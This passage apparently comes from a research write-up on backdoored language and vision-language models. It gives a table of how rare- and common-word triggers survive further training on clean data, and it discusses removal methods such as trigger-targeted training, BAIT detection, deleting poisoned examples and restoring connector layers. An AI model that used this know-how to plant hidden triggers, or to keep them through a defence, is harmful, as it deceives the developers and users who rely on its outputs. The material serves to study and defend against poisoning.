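| Rare words, film reviews | 100% | 99.89% | 90.88% | 91.54% |
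| Rare words, offensive tweets | 100% | 99.35% | 81.96% | 81.72% |
| Rare words, news | 100% | 94.18% | 93.97% | 94.18% |
| Common words, film reviews | 93.30% | 65.64% | 90.33% | 91.17% |
| Common words, offensive tweets | 98.86% | 95.96% | 81.72% | 82.65% |
| Common words, news | 100% | 94.40% | 93.73% | 94.07% |

Further training on clean data barely reduced accuracy but left the rare-word backdoors largely intact. Backdoors triggered by common words in film reviews weakened the most, probably because clean reviews contained those words with correct labels. Clean data would hardly ever contain a string found by character-by-character search, so further training would give the model few chances to unlearn its response.

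Training the model to respond correctly when the trigger is present, as in *BadLLM-TG*, should work better, but the defender must first find the trigger or another input that activates the same backdoor. Peng and colleagues cite 2024 work which found that backdoors can lie dormant after a defence and become active again, so a removal that seems successful may not last.

If BAIT or a count of repeated captions reveals the false response, a developer who still has the training data can remove the backdoor more dependably by deleting every example that contains that response and training again from the original model. In VL-Trojan's setting, the backdoor can form only in the connecting layers. Restoring those layers to their state before instruction tuning removes the backdoor if the original model was clean, but it also removes everything else the model learned in that stage. Training on the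 cleaned data can restore the useful part. For the models in *VL-Trojan*, this would mean repeating the three passes through the data that Liang and colleagues ran on an A100 GPU.
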